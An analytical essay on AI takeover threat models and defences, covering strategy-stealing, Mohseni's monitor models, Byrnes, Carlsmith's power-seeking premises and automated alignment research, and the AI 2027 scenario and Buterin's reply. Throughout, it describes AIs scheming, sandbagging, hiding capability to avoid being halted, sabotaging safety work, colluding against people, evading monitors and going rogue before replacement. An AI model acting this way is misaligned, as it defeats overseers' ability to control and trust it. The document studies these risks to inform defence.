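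### Keeping control and keeping up

Christiano concludes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is close enough to the truth that people can act as if it were, and then study the ways it might fail. He adds that a large majority can do better than copy a minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority from doing harm. Most of the 23 readers who answered a poll attached to the essay were less confident. Their median probability that the approximation is good enough was 28%, and only four went above 50%. Kokotajlo gave 21%. The respondents were self-selected, so the poll shows only that people who had thought about the assumption often doubted it.

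Wei Dai, another writer on the forum, objected that people might have to give up control of their AI to keep up with the attacker. Many alignment researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that its users can correct it and stay in charge. But a corrigible AI has to respect its users' mistakes, including their failure to understand a subtle plan, and a misaligned AI can exploit those mistakes. Wei Dai's example is a person playing chess against a superhuman AI. The person may know that the opponent is getting better positions but can't stop this without handing every decision to another AI that plays purely to win.

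Christiano replied that users would not have to understand each step. They could ask an AI to make them money and keep them in control of the company and its profits, and the AI would work out how. If it didn't know what they ultimately wanted, it could get into a good position and ask them later.

A chess player can safely let an AI choose every move because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. In politics or war, people would have to judge whether they were still in control, and Christiano grants that users may be unable to tell. His reply therefore works if alignment has succeeded and people know it has. Developers who are less sure will probably keep people involved in the AI's decisions and restrict what it may do, and each precaution makes the defenders' AI a little slower or less capable than the attacker's.

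### Defenders who grow a little more slowly

Christiano doesn't calculate what happens if the defenders' AI is slightly worse, so the arithmetic here is an illustration with invented growth rates and is not his. Suppose the attacker starts with 1% of resources and multiplies them by a in each period, while the defenders start with 99% and multiply theirs by d. The two sides are level after

n = ln 99 / ln(a/d)

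periods. In the table, the attacker's resources triple in each period.

| Defenders' growth per period | Periods until the sides are level | Attacker's share after 10 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 11 | 37% |
| 2.5-fold | 25 | 6% |
| 2.8-fold | 67 | 2% |
| 3-fold | never | 1% |

If a period is a month, defenders who double their resources each month are overtaken within a year, while defenders who grow 2.8-fold each month have more than five years. Growth rates matter more here than the starting split. If the attacker began with 0.01% instead of 1%, it would take 23 periods instead of 11 to catch up with defenders who double. If it began with 1%, raising the defenders' growth from 2-fold to 2.8-fold would give them another 55 periods.

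A small gap therefore delays the threat without removing it. The delay may matter a lot, because nothing can keep tripling for long. Sixty-seven triplings would multiply the attacker's resources by about 10³². If the world's resources can grow a millionfold before energy or materials run out, the attacker ends up with about 90% of them against defenders who double, but only about 2.5% against defenders who grow 2.8-fold. An attacker with 2.5% might still be dangerous, especially if attack is easier than defence.

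The gap can also arise when both sides have equally good AI. Suppose every unit of resources earns two more units each period. An attacker that reinvests everything triples its resources each period. Defenders who consume half of their earnings only double theirs, and those who consume a tenth grow theirs 2.8-fold. Christiano is right to call spending a one-time disadvantage if people set aside a fixed fund and never touch it, but the disadvantage compounds if they keep living off part of the earnings.

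Defenders can make up for slower growth by finding and destroying enough of the attacker's resources in each period. If the attacker's resources triple, defenders must destroy a third of them if their own resources double, but only a fifteenth if their own grow 2.8-fold. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, derives a similar condition for a population of AI variants that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants give people a share x of their resources, and misaligned ones give nothing. If monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and remove a fraction σ of its resources, the misaligned variants spread whenever σq is less than x. So if aligned AI gives people a fifth of its resources, monitors that catch half of the misaligned variants must take more than two-fifths of those variants' resources.

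The condition is harder to meet if the monitors are drawn from the AI population they watch, because they become less reliable as misaligned variants spread. Suppose they would catch 80% of misaligned variants if all the monitors were honest, and remove half the resources of those they catch, with x still a fifth. By Mohseni's formula, misaligned variants die out if they make up less than half of the population and take over if they make up more. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population.

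The defenders are strongest at the start, when they outnumber the attacker 99 to 1, so they should act as early as they can. But they have to know which systems to act against. Mohseni also considers a case in which people would halt a very capable AI if they knew how capable it was. If such AIs are not too common and hiding their ability is easy enough, they all hide it, including the aligned ones, because they would rather not be halted. Tests of capability then fail to identify the systems people are worried about, and a system that conceals its ability is not necessarily hostile.

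People can also slow the attacker's relative growth by helping its competitors. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models aligned AI as growing more slowly in ordinary times because it spends resources on serving people. But copies of one system share software and hardware, so a single fault can disable them all. If people first restore the systems that have served them well after such a failure, aligned AI may grow faster in the long run. This works only if people can identify the right systems and AI still needs people to restart it. Lo and Zhao also find that people may stop checking the systems, since whoever does so bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit.

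### Byrnes on why good AI might not stop bad AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave the strategy-stealing assumption a probability of 20% in the poll. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he argues that even powerful, good AGIs would in many scenarios fail to stop bad ones, because attack is easier than defence, people will not trust the good AGIs, resources are limited, and somebody has to prevent bad AGIs from existing. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems.

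The remedies Byrnes thinks might work are extreme. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, build a massive defence system after an AGI has caused a catastrophe, or rely on friendly AGIs that are not corrigible. The last option resolves Wei Dai's dilemma by giving up control. Such an AGI would not have to wait for human approval, but nobody could correct it if its goals were slightly wrong. Byrnes thinks people are unlikely to adopt any of the three, partly because responsible actors are reluctant to use AGI aggressively and a flawed attempt could be disastrous.

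His reasons may be weaker if people start building defences years before a dangerous AGI exists. His first reason is that attack is easier. In the example above, an attacker that can win with a tenth of the defenders' resources needs 6 periods instead of 11 against defenders who double, and 33 instead of 67 against those who grow 2.8-fold. Early work can reduce this advantage where a defence lasts, as a software repair does. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that tools for finding software flaws can also help attackers, so they favour the defence only if defenders get them first and use them. The report also cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. In biology, early preparation weakens Christiano's first reason without removing it. Better ventilation would help against many airborne diseases, including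 unknown ones, but a vaccine usually has to wait until somebody has identified the disease.

Preparation helps most with distrust of AI. In an emergency nobody has time to check an AI's advice, but over several years people can test how well an air filter or a repaired program performs, even if they distrust the AI that designed it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that AI can carry out attacks in minutes rather than weeks, so some defences must act without waiting for approval, and distrust remains a problem for those.

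An early start spreads the cost of defence over more years, but spending a tenth of earnings on protection still slows the defenders' growth as much as consuming that tenth would. The protection has to make up for this by preventing losses or destroying some of the attacker's resources. Many organisations would also be slow to install protections that others had built.

Byrnes's point about prevention is the hardest to answer. Defences built in advance don't stop anyone from making another dangerous AGI, so they have to hold against each new one. But some of these AGIs may not be patient. Barten and Martin argue that an AI that expects its developers to shut it down may prefer a small chance of takeover to certain defeat. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that a model due for replacement within months may have to go rogue as soon as it has any chance of winning. Such an AI can't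 wait 67 periods for its resources to catch up, so it would have to attack while it was still weaker than the defenders. If it failed, the defenders would learn which defences to repair before a stronger AI attacked.

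## Carlsmith on the period when AI can help but cannot take over

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic but publishes these views as his own, thinks people should get as much help from AI as possible while it is still too weak to take over and would probably lose if it tried. But his earlier paper, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), defined dangerous systems by what they could do in the world as it was then, and considered defenders with AI only towards the end of the argument.

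### A definition that uses today's world

Carlsmith's 2021 argument is about AI systems that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and that understand the world well enough to foresee what gaining power over people would do for them. These systems also outperform the best humans at some set of tasks, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking and persuasion, that "grant significant power in today's world" when done at an advanced level.

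The third property is defined relative to a fixed world, as Bostrom's two baselines are. Carlsmith admits that the skills that bring power can change dramatically as technology changes. He deliberately set the bar low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening even in large numbers, because he wanted a necessary condition for danger rather than a sufficient one.

This wording makes it easier for an AI to qualify and leaves the question of whether it could win to a later step. If Carlsmith had written "in the world of the time", fewer systems would qualify, but those that did would be more likely to succeed, so the overall risk should be about the same. It would be a mistake to use the easier definition in the first step and then assume that any AI that meets it would beat whoever opposes it.

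### What the AI would be up against

Carlsmith writes that whether an attempt to gain power succeeds depends on the opposition as well as on the AI's ability, and he expects the opposition to be much better equipped than it was in 2021. It would have AI systems that are not agents, specialised agents with short-term goals, and other systems that people have got to behave well in at least some contexts. An AI that outperforms the best individual workers might still lose to large organisations that use aligned AI, and an AI hacker would face the defences that exist at the time.

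Carlsmith also gives reasons why the spread of AI could help the attacker. Automated factories, laboratories and weapons are easier for an AI to take over than ones that need human workers, so it would need fewer accomplices. Safe AI may also cost more or do less than risky AI, which would put careful defenders at a disadvantage.

Rivalry between AIs does not reassure Carlsmith much. No single human rules the world, he points out, yet chimpanzees have no say in how it is run. If nearly all the most capable systems sought power and also ran most of the economy, he thinks people would be in a weak position however much the systems competed. Some systems might behave well for years and turn on people only after others had thrown society into disorder. People might also reach a stalemate with an AI that had made too many copies of itself to delete without shutting down the internet. They could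 then try to share power with it, but he doubts this would last.

### Changing one premise

Carlsmith divides his argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column of the table, which is not his, covers whether each probability would change if the defenders had better AI.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Effect of better AI for the defenders |
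|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | None, since the definition refers to today's world |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Slightly lower, if specialised tools already do the work |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power if deployed are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | Somewhat lower, since close monitoring can keep a flawed system in line |
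| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Lower |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | Much lower |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5.1%. The choice of opponent matters most for premise 5, where Carlsmith's 40% already assumes that defenders have some AI. If they had none and premise 5 rose to 80%, the total would be 10.3%. If they had much better AI than he assumed and premise 5 fell to 10%, the total would be 1.3%. These two replacement values are invented to illustrate how much the opponent can change the result. Even if premise 5 were certain, the total would be only 12.8%, because the first four premises limit it. For a reader who is sure of those four, the same replacement values give a wider range, from 9.5% if defenders have much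 better AI to 76% if they have none.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to over 10% without giving new figures for the individual premises. If he had changed only premise 5, its probability would have had to rise from 40% to more than 78%, so he had probably changed his mind about several premises. He calls the numbers unstable and says his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% with his mood.

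Good defences would affect premise 4 as well as premise 5, because they would also prevent many of the trillion-dollar failures. Suppose strong and weak defences are equally likely. With weak defences, a trillion-dollar failure has a 90% chance of happening and then a 50% chance of growing into a takeover. With strong defences, the chances are 40% and 17.5%. These invented figures are consistent with Carlsmith's overall 65% and 40%, but the total risk is 8.9% with weak defences and 1.4% with strong ones. His 5% could therefore be an average of two very different situations. If a trillion-dollar failure did happen, the chance that the defences were weak would rise from 50% to 69%.

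Carlsmith expects smaller failures first, which he calls warning shots, and thinks they would prompt better countermeasures, but he doubts this would be enough. Like Christiano, he warns that punishing the bad behaviour developers catch may not remove the motive behind it. More capable systems would also misbehave less often where people could catch them, so the warnings might stop while the problem remained.

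### A range of ability that depends on the defences

By 2025 Carlsmith's strategy centred on "AI for AI safety", the use of AI labour to improve civilisation's ability to keep AI under control. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), he applied this idea to alignment research. He uses "sweet spot" for a situation in which AIs can't do catastrophic harm and people are getting a great deal of high-quality work from them. Catastrophic harm here includes harm that the work itself makes possible. For example, an AI too weak to take over could hide a flaw in the training method for its successor.

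In the riskier range beyond the sweet spot, AIs could disempower people but don't, so whether people stay in control depends on what the AIs want. Inside the sweet spot, control depends on what the AIs are able to do, so helpers that would betray people if they could may still be useful. Karnofsky's scenario, in which the helpers join the attack, is fatal only if it happens after the AIs have left the sweet spot. Yudkowsky's claim that safe AI is too weak to help implies that there is no sweet spot.

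The upper limit of the sweet spot rises whenever people improve their defences. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith names three abilities that determine how well a civilisation copes. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI safely, and he counts making the wider world harder to attack as part of this. Risk evaluation means tracking and forecasting the danger, and capability restraint means being able to steer or slow development when safety requires it.

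A simple model, which is not Carlsmith's, shows how these abilities affect the length of the useful period. Suppose AI becomes very useful for safety at level 60 and could take over at level 100, given today's countermeasures. If AI gains g points a year and better countermeasures raise the takeover level by h points a year, the period lasts

(100 − 60) / (g − h)

years.

| Yearly rise in the takeover level | AI gains 20 points a year | AI gains 40 points a year |
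|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 1 year |
| 10 | 4 years | 1.3 years |
| 15 | 8 years | 1.6 years |
| 30 | no end | 4 years |

Countermeasures that raise the takeover level by 15 points a year add six years to the period when AI improves slowly, but only about seven months when it improves twice as fast. Carlsmith worries most about the second kind of scenario, in which AI speeds up AI development while safety work still depends on a small number of slow human researchers. If AI doubled the speed of both AI development and safety work, so that g went from 20 to 40 and h from 15 to 30, the period would shrink from eight years to four, but people would get as much defensive work done in four years as they would have in eight.

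The model treats ability as a single number and assumes that people know the takeover level. If the true level were 80 and nobody improved the defences, an AI gaining 20 points a year would leave the sweet spot after one year, but people would believe for another year that it was still there. Risk evaluation therefore matters as much as the defences.

### Whether there will be a useful period

Carlsmith expects that any AI able to seize control could also do alignment research as well as the best people, partly because a rogue AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. So for some time before a takeover, somebody would probably have AIs able to do this research.

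The argument gives a reason to expect a useful period but not a long one. An AI might also take over through hacking and persuasion and leave alignment research until afterwards, in which case its research skills could develop too late to help anyone else. Carlsmith does not claim that developers would get the research out of these AIs, and most of the essay is about the ways they could fail.

A LessWrong comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests that research on making AI more capable may be easier to automate than research on making it safe. Developers can measure capability through revenue, or eventually through the world's output of chips and electricity, but they have to rely on fallible human judgement to assess alignment. They can also try again after a failed attempt to make AI more capable, but may not be able to after a failure of alignment. If the commenter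 is right, AI will speed up work on capability, which strengthens the potential attacker, before it speeds up work on safety.

Carlsmith partly agrees. Much capability research aims to make a number go up, which is easy to check. He thinks a good deal of alignment research can be tested by experiment, like ordinary science, but some is more like philosophy, where people can only think about an argument and disagree. He would automate the testable part first and use the results to learn how to check the rest. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps readers who missed the mistakes to notice them.

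Carlsmith worries less about checking AI work on computer security, forecasting or chip monitoring, because people can more easily see whether it succeeds. A society would also need similar work to resist an attack. AI may therefore strengthen the world's defences before it can do much to solve alignment, which would lengthen the useful period without ending the danger.

### Helpers that sabotage or hold back

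Checking an AI's work is harder if the AI is scheming, meaning it pretends to cooperate while seeking power for itself. Carlsmith compares this to a manager reviewing an employee's work. A manager who worries about honest mistakes, or about an employee angling for a good review, can use ordinary checks, but one who suspects an employee of trying to ruin the company needs much stricter ones. Scientists have seldom had to check each other's work for deliberate sabotage, so their good record of checking it is only partly reassuring.

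A schemer might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Strict checks would keep out its bad research but would not produce the good research it was withholding. An AI could therefore waste the period when it could have helped, without doing anything that looked hostile.

Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of early 2025 were scheming, and plausible that the first AIs able to do expert research would not scheme either, especially if they arrived soon and resembled those models. If they did scheme, developers might detect it and train it away. Developers could also use scheming AIs for work that people can check thoroughly, while blocking every way the AIs could escape or manipulate anyone. He finds this option frightening and thinks developers should first look for another plan. If they do use it, he wants it to last only until the research allows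 them to rule out scheming.

### How developers could waste the time

Even honest and capable AI helpers can't help if nobody gives them the work. Carlsmith says the plan could fail for lack of time, computing power, staff or attention from leaders, and that he has no clever answer to these problems. Outsiders can't easily tell how much developers devote to safety. OpenAI's count of agent-workdays, for example, covers its whole research organisation, so it doesn't show how much of the work was for defence.

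Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) argues that even if AIs do all the alignment work, it matters how long they have to do it. A developer could slow down on its own and use the time to work on safety, but only while its lead lasts. Carlsmith therefore also supports national regulation and international agreements. He doesn't expect one pause to solve the problem, so he wants restraint to apply again at each new level of AI, with a way to approve the next step.

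Countries may be more willing to slow down than the usual picture of an arms race suggests. In Carlsmith's example, there is a 50% chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, your country does better to rush too. But if the rival is holding back, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the extinction risk, and winning the race may not be worth that. Each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Carlsmith admits that a government that doesn't believe in the danger would rush anyway.

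A pause also can't keep everyone else inside the sweet spot for long. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He notes that a pause could slow this progress and that AI research by AIs could speed it up. He thinks a large coalition that controlled chips could hold dangerous AI back for at least a few years, and that these would be the most valuable years, since researchers would solve the easiest problems first. If researchers spent those years improving countermeasures, the secret project's AI would have to be more capable to take over than the leader's AI would have had to be when the pause began.

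## The dispute between AI 2027 and Vitalik Buterin

Carlsmith's plan needs a period in which AI is useful for defence but too weak to take over. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues (2025), that period lasts a few months and people waste it. The scenario was their best guess at how superhuman AI might arrive, written after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for this, though their median forecasts were somewhat later. The scenario has two endings, a "race" ending in which everyone dies and a "slowdown" ending in which people stay in control.

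AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In July Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum, objected that in its race ending only the hostile AI is armed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, and others replied on the forum LessWrong. The exchange is unusually direct about whom a hostile AI would have to beat.

### Who holds which AI

In AI 2027, the fictional American company OpenBrain leads its American rivals by three to nine months. DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, an OpenBrain system. An older system that monitors OpenBrain's network detects the transfer too late to stop it. By August, DeepCent is only two months behind.

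In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses each system to help build and supervise the next. Agent-3 arrives in March 2027 and writes code better than any person. Agent-4 arrives in September and does AI research better than any person, with 300,000 copies running at about 50 times human thinking speed. It has goals of its own and plans to build a successor that serves them.

In AI 2027, a weaker AI, Agent-3, discovers that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its results on some safety research, which suggests that Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also detect thoughts of deception and takeover where it has no reason to have them. But the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind, so a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Until that vote, weaker AI gives people the help that the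 aided baseline promises, by warning them about Agent-4.

Agent-4 then builds Agent-5. OpenBrain still monitors it with Agents 2, 3 and 4, but Agents 2 and 3 are obsolete and Agent-4 is on Agent-5's side. Agent-5 could perhaps attempt a coup in December 2027, but people could probably still switch it off, so it gains influence by advising officials and trading favours. AI 2027 says the story would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. It also says that December was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

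In 2028 DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned, recognises what Agent-5 is doing, and the two agree to support each other against people. They persuade their governments to enter an arms race that gives the AIs factories and weapons, and by the end of the year the factories are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, replaces them both. People believe it will serve America and China, but it serves a compromise between the two AIs and "has no rival". In mid-2030 it infects almost everyone with a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

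People have plenty of AI throughout the AI 2027 scenario, and by mid-2028 anyone can use Agent-5, but every strong system works for the attacker. This corresponds to q = 1 in the example with invented numbers near the start of this report, where q is the chance that the helpers side with the attacker.

### Buterin's defences

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) accepts the pace of AI 2027 for the sake of argument, though he expects superhuman AI later than 2027. He objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. This does not fit the story's chart of new technologies, which includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029 even in the race ending. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

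Buterin proposes three measures against disease. The first is cleaner indoor air, achieved with ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light. The second is sensors that tell people within hours that they are infected and detect viruses nobody has seen before. The third is locally made treatments that strengthen the immune system. He guesses that together these would cut transmission by factors of 4, 3 and 1.5, or 18 in all, and gives a range of 10 to 20. Estimates of R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune, usually run from 12 to 18 for measles. Dividing by 18 brings that down to 1 or less and the disease dies out, but dividing by 10 leaves it above 1, so stopping measles would require the upper part of Buterin's range.

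He also needs nearly everyone to be protected. Suppose the protected places account for 90% of ordinary transmission and the rest have no protection. The share of transmission that remains is

0.1 + 0.9/18 = 0.15

so the 18-fold reduction shrinks to less than 7-fold. If half of ordinary transmission happens in protected places, it shrinks to less than 2-fold. An attacker who releases a disease in many cities at once also needs less onward spread. Yudkowsky's question in the LessWrong thread, why nobody builds such remedies in advance, therefore applies to air filters as much as to software.

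Buterin concedes that these measures would not stop mosquito-sized drones or mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. He expects any full biological war with an AI to be extremely dangerous. But he argues that an AI already in a powerful position might not attack if the attack would probably fail in part. Agent-5's behavior in December 2027 supports him, since it waits for this reason. However, waiting makes Agent-5 stronger in the story, so deterrence helps people only if they gain more from the delay than the AI does.

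Buterin says three conditions must hold for protection to reach more than a few enthusiasts. Consensus-1 must not control all the local authorities that run physical security, be able to hack everyone's defences at once, or control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare. He thinks the first could go either way, depending on whether governments adopt locally developed, open-source systems or all rely on one contractor. He thinks pessimists give up too early on the other two.

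Buterin expects defence against hacking to win in the end. He argues that an AI that finds software flaws is dangerous while only the attacker has it. Once it is widely available, developers can run it before they release a program, and AI can also write mathematical proofs that code meets its specification. His statistical evidence is weak. It is a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, compiled by an AI research tool. He expects flaws to persist where it is hard to describe what people want, but doubts that this applies to the systems that keep people alive. He seems to dismiss the problem too quickly, because the control software of a power station has to tell legitimate commands from illegitimate ones, and an attacker who has persuaded an operator can send a legitimate one.

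Buterin wants to counter persuasion with less centralised media and an AI assistant on each person's own device that is explicitly loyal to them. He cites a Taiwanese app that checks messages for suspicious links and rumours. A superhuman persuader would then face a person with a slightly weaker AI analyst. He admits that getting everyone to use one in time would be very hard, but thinks it may be enough to equip politicians, civil servants and key company staff. These assistants would be better at exposing lies than at countering the lobbying in *AI 2027*, because Agent-5 often gives officials good advice and mostly tells them what they already believe.

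Buterin concludes that people can influence whether the leading AI could eliminate everyone else. He still favours slowing AI down, ideally through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and still supports alignment work. But he warns that restricting open models and racing China both help one project get far ahead, and that a single dominant AI leaves people without countermeasures if it is misaligned.

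### Who would build them

Kokotajlo agreed with much of this, including the warnings about open models and about relying on one dominant AI. He disagreed with Buterin's preference for protecting potential victims over hunting attackers. He wrote that societies hunt murderers because they can't make everyone impossible to murder, and that it matters above all that the most powerful AI at any time is aligned.

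Kokotajlo's main answer was that nobody in the race ending ever learns how to make AI loyal. He would expect wearable protection against disease if an aligned superintelligence were competing with the misaligned ones. Without an aligned one, only OpenBrain's AIs and their offshoots would be developing such protection, and they would sabotage any that threatened their plans. He added that he imagines the leading AIs and companies absorbing or crushing their competitors during 2028, which would explain why nobody else is armed. He acknowledged that the race ending does not describe this step, so Buterin had good reason to notice the gap.

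Abram Demski, another commenter, made the same point about the defences. They would all come from AI, and the best AIs would belong to one coalition, which could fail to invent defences that stood in its way or could make poor versions of them. He thought Buterin's argument needed a world with many more independent powers. Even hundreds of leading companies might not be enough, because they would train their systems with similar methods and data.

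Tom Davidson replied that withholding defensive ideas could expose the AI. Employees could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up their own list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, that would be evidence that it was holding back, and developers could train it not to.

Kokotajlo answered by comparing the AI to OpenAI. Many people want OpenAI to adopt rules that would stop a few executives from gaining unaccountable power. OpenAI's failure to pioneer such rules has not convinced the public that it is malicious, because people disagree about what it ought to do. An AI could likewise fund many impressive defensive projects and leave out the few that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden objected that a company's staff have more power over their AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted that the situation would be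 different if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted the AI, but he expects the company's leaders to trust it.

Davidson's check can reveal only omissions that experts can think of. Experts can think of most of Buterin's nearer-term defences, since filters, ultraviolet lamps and virus sequencing already exist and engineers can measure how well they work. Sabotage would be easier to hide in software or in treatments that nobody yet understands.

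Buterin and Kokotajlo agree that defence depends on the defenders' AI not being too far behind the attacker's. Buterin writes that defence is unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead, and Kokotajlo grants that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack in time. They also agree that defence has better prospects if superhuman AI arrives later. They disagree about whether such a rival will exist, which depends on how many developers are near the front and how likely each is to build an AI that people can trust.

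In the table, which uses invented numbers, each developer has a 20% chance of producing a trustworthy AI. In the last column, that 20% combines a 50% chance that the methods all the developers share cannot work with a 40% chance of success for each developer if those methods can work.

| Developers near the front | Chance that at least one succeeds, if independent | The same, if they share methods that may be hopeless |
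|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 39% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% |

If developers were independent, Buterin's wish to spread AI widely would do a lot of good. If Demski is right about shared methods, the benefit runs out after a few developers, and people gain more from a different training method than from another company. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought learning to evaluate alignment was more important than building an aligned human-level AI. Without a reliable test, people might have a trustworthy AI and not know which one it was.

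### How many months is too many

A trustworthy AI also has to become capable enough in time. Kokotajlo thinks a friendly AI six months behind the hostile one would probably lose, because the stronger AI could find an attack the weaker one had not thought of. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier even while AI was speeding up its own development. But he expects making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than three months. Davidson answered that a takeover would take years because it needs physical infrastructure, so a six-month delay seems fine.

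The dates in *AI 2027* show why they differ. OpenBrain reaches full superintelligence, an AI much better than the best person at every cognitive task, in December 2027. A rival following the same path some months behind would by then have reached these milestones.

| Rival's delay | Its latest milestone in December 2027 |
|---|---|
| 1 month | AI vastly better than the best human AI researcher (November) |
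| 3 months | AI better than the best human AI researcher (August) |
| 6 months | AI better than the best human programmer at AI work (March) |
| 9 months | The same, only just reached |

A rival six months behind would be badly outmatched at that moment, which supports Kokotajlo. But the rival would have its own superintelligence by June 2028, and Consensus-1 does not attack until mid-2030. So a six-month lead is decisive only if the leader uses it to stop the rival. In August 2027 of the story, the White House prepares to seize other companies' data centres if America's lead is in danger, which would stop the rival and raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. One of Davidson's reasons for not merging everything into one project is that several labs might try to solve alignment and only one might succeed.

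Current measurements of the gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed models fall around the disputed range. Epoch AI (2026) compares models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months on a narrower test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

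The open-weight gap matters for Buterin's personal assistants because an AI that runs on the user's own device would probably be an open model. The highest-scoring open model on Epoch AI's list is Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 151.6. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8. Kokotajlo predicted that American leaders would not trust an analyst that DeepCent designed, and officials might have the same doubts about Kimi.

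The leading closed developers are closer together. The next table shows how long some leading models stayed ahead of a particular competitor, based on Epoch AI's scores and release dates.

| Model | Score | Competing company's model that passed it | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 153.5 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 153.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
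| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 155.9 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 156.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 14 |

All but one of these leads lasted eight weeks or less. The scores have wide margins of error (about 146 to 158 for GPT-5), so a difference of a point or two means little. By this measure, the leading companies were about as close in early 2026 as Kokotajlo hoped they would be.

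Public release dates can mislead, however, because a company may use a model internally for months before selling it, as OpenBrain does. By September 2027, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week, so a rival eight weeks behind would be behind by eight years of ordinary progress. AI 2027 predicts that this progress will run into limits, after which the rival could catch up. The lead may also shrink as research speeds up, for the reason that made Kokotajlo correct his 2019 argument.

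### Surviving an attack and winning a war

Kokotajlo accepted that Buterin's measures might prevent a sudden, total defeat, but he did not think they would stop Consensus-1 from winning the war that followed. Even with a power grid that resisted hacking, he argued, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones from the world's two largest economies. He also thought a real conflict would be messier than the one in the story, which he and his co-authors had kept simple and short.

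Finnveden discussed Buterin's first precondition, that no single AI controls all physical security. He doubted that police forces with their own AI could resist a national army, but suggested that a government might buy AI for different military units from different companies. Kokotajlo expected the United States to reject this because it would slow the race against China and because officials would already trust OpenBrain's AI. Finnveden worried more that all the companies' systems might be misaligned and cooperate with each other.

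Killing everyone would be hard even without good defences. In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, studied how AI might cause human extinction. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that they judged it possible but extremely difficult, and that they thought nuclear war and climate change were unlikely to cause it and pandemics were a bigger threat. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a disease killing 99.99% of eight billion people would still leave 800,000 alive.

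This supports Buterin's doubts about the clean annihilation in the race ending, but it is much weaker evidence that people would keep control, since 800,000 scattered survivors could not run a modern economy, let alone fight one run by robots. In the story, people lose control more than two years before they die. An AI's need for human workers would deter it strongly in 2027 but hardly at all by 2030, when Consensus-1 has its own robot economy.

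### Would a misaligned AI rather deal with people?

Davidson was more hopeful than Finnveden that people could recruit one misaligned AI against the others. A single faction that sided with people could expose the rest. People can also make promises through courts and other institutions they are committed to upholding, while an AI that lies and breaks the law to seize power gives its partners reason to doubt its word. He compared the plotting AIs to revolutionaries who turn on one another after winning.

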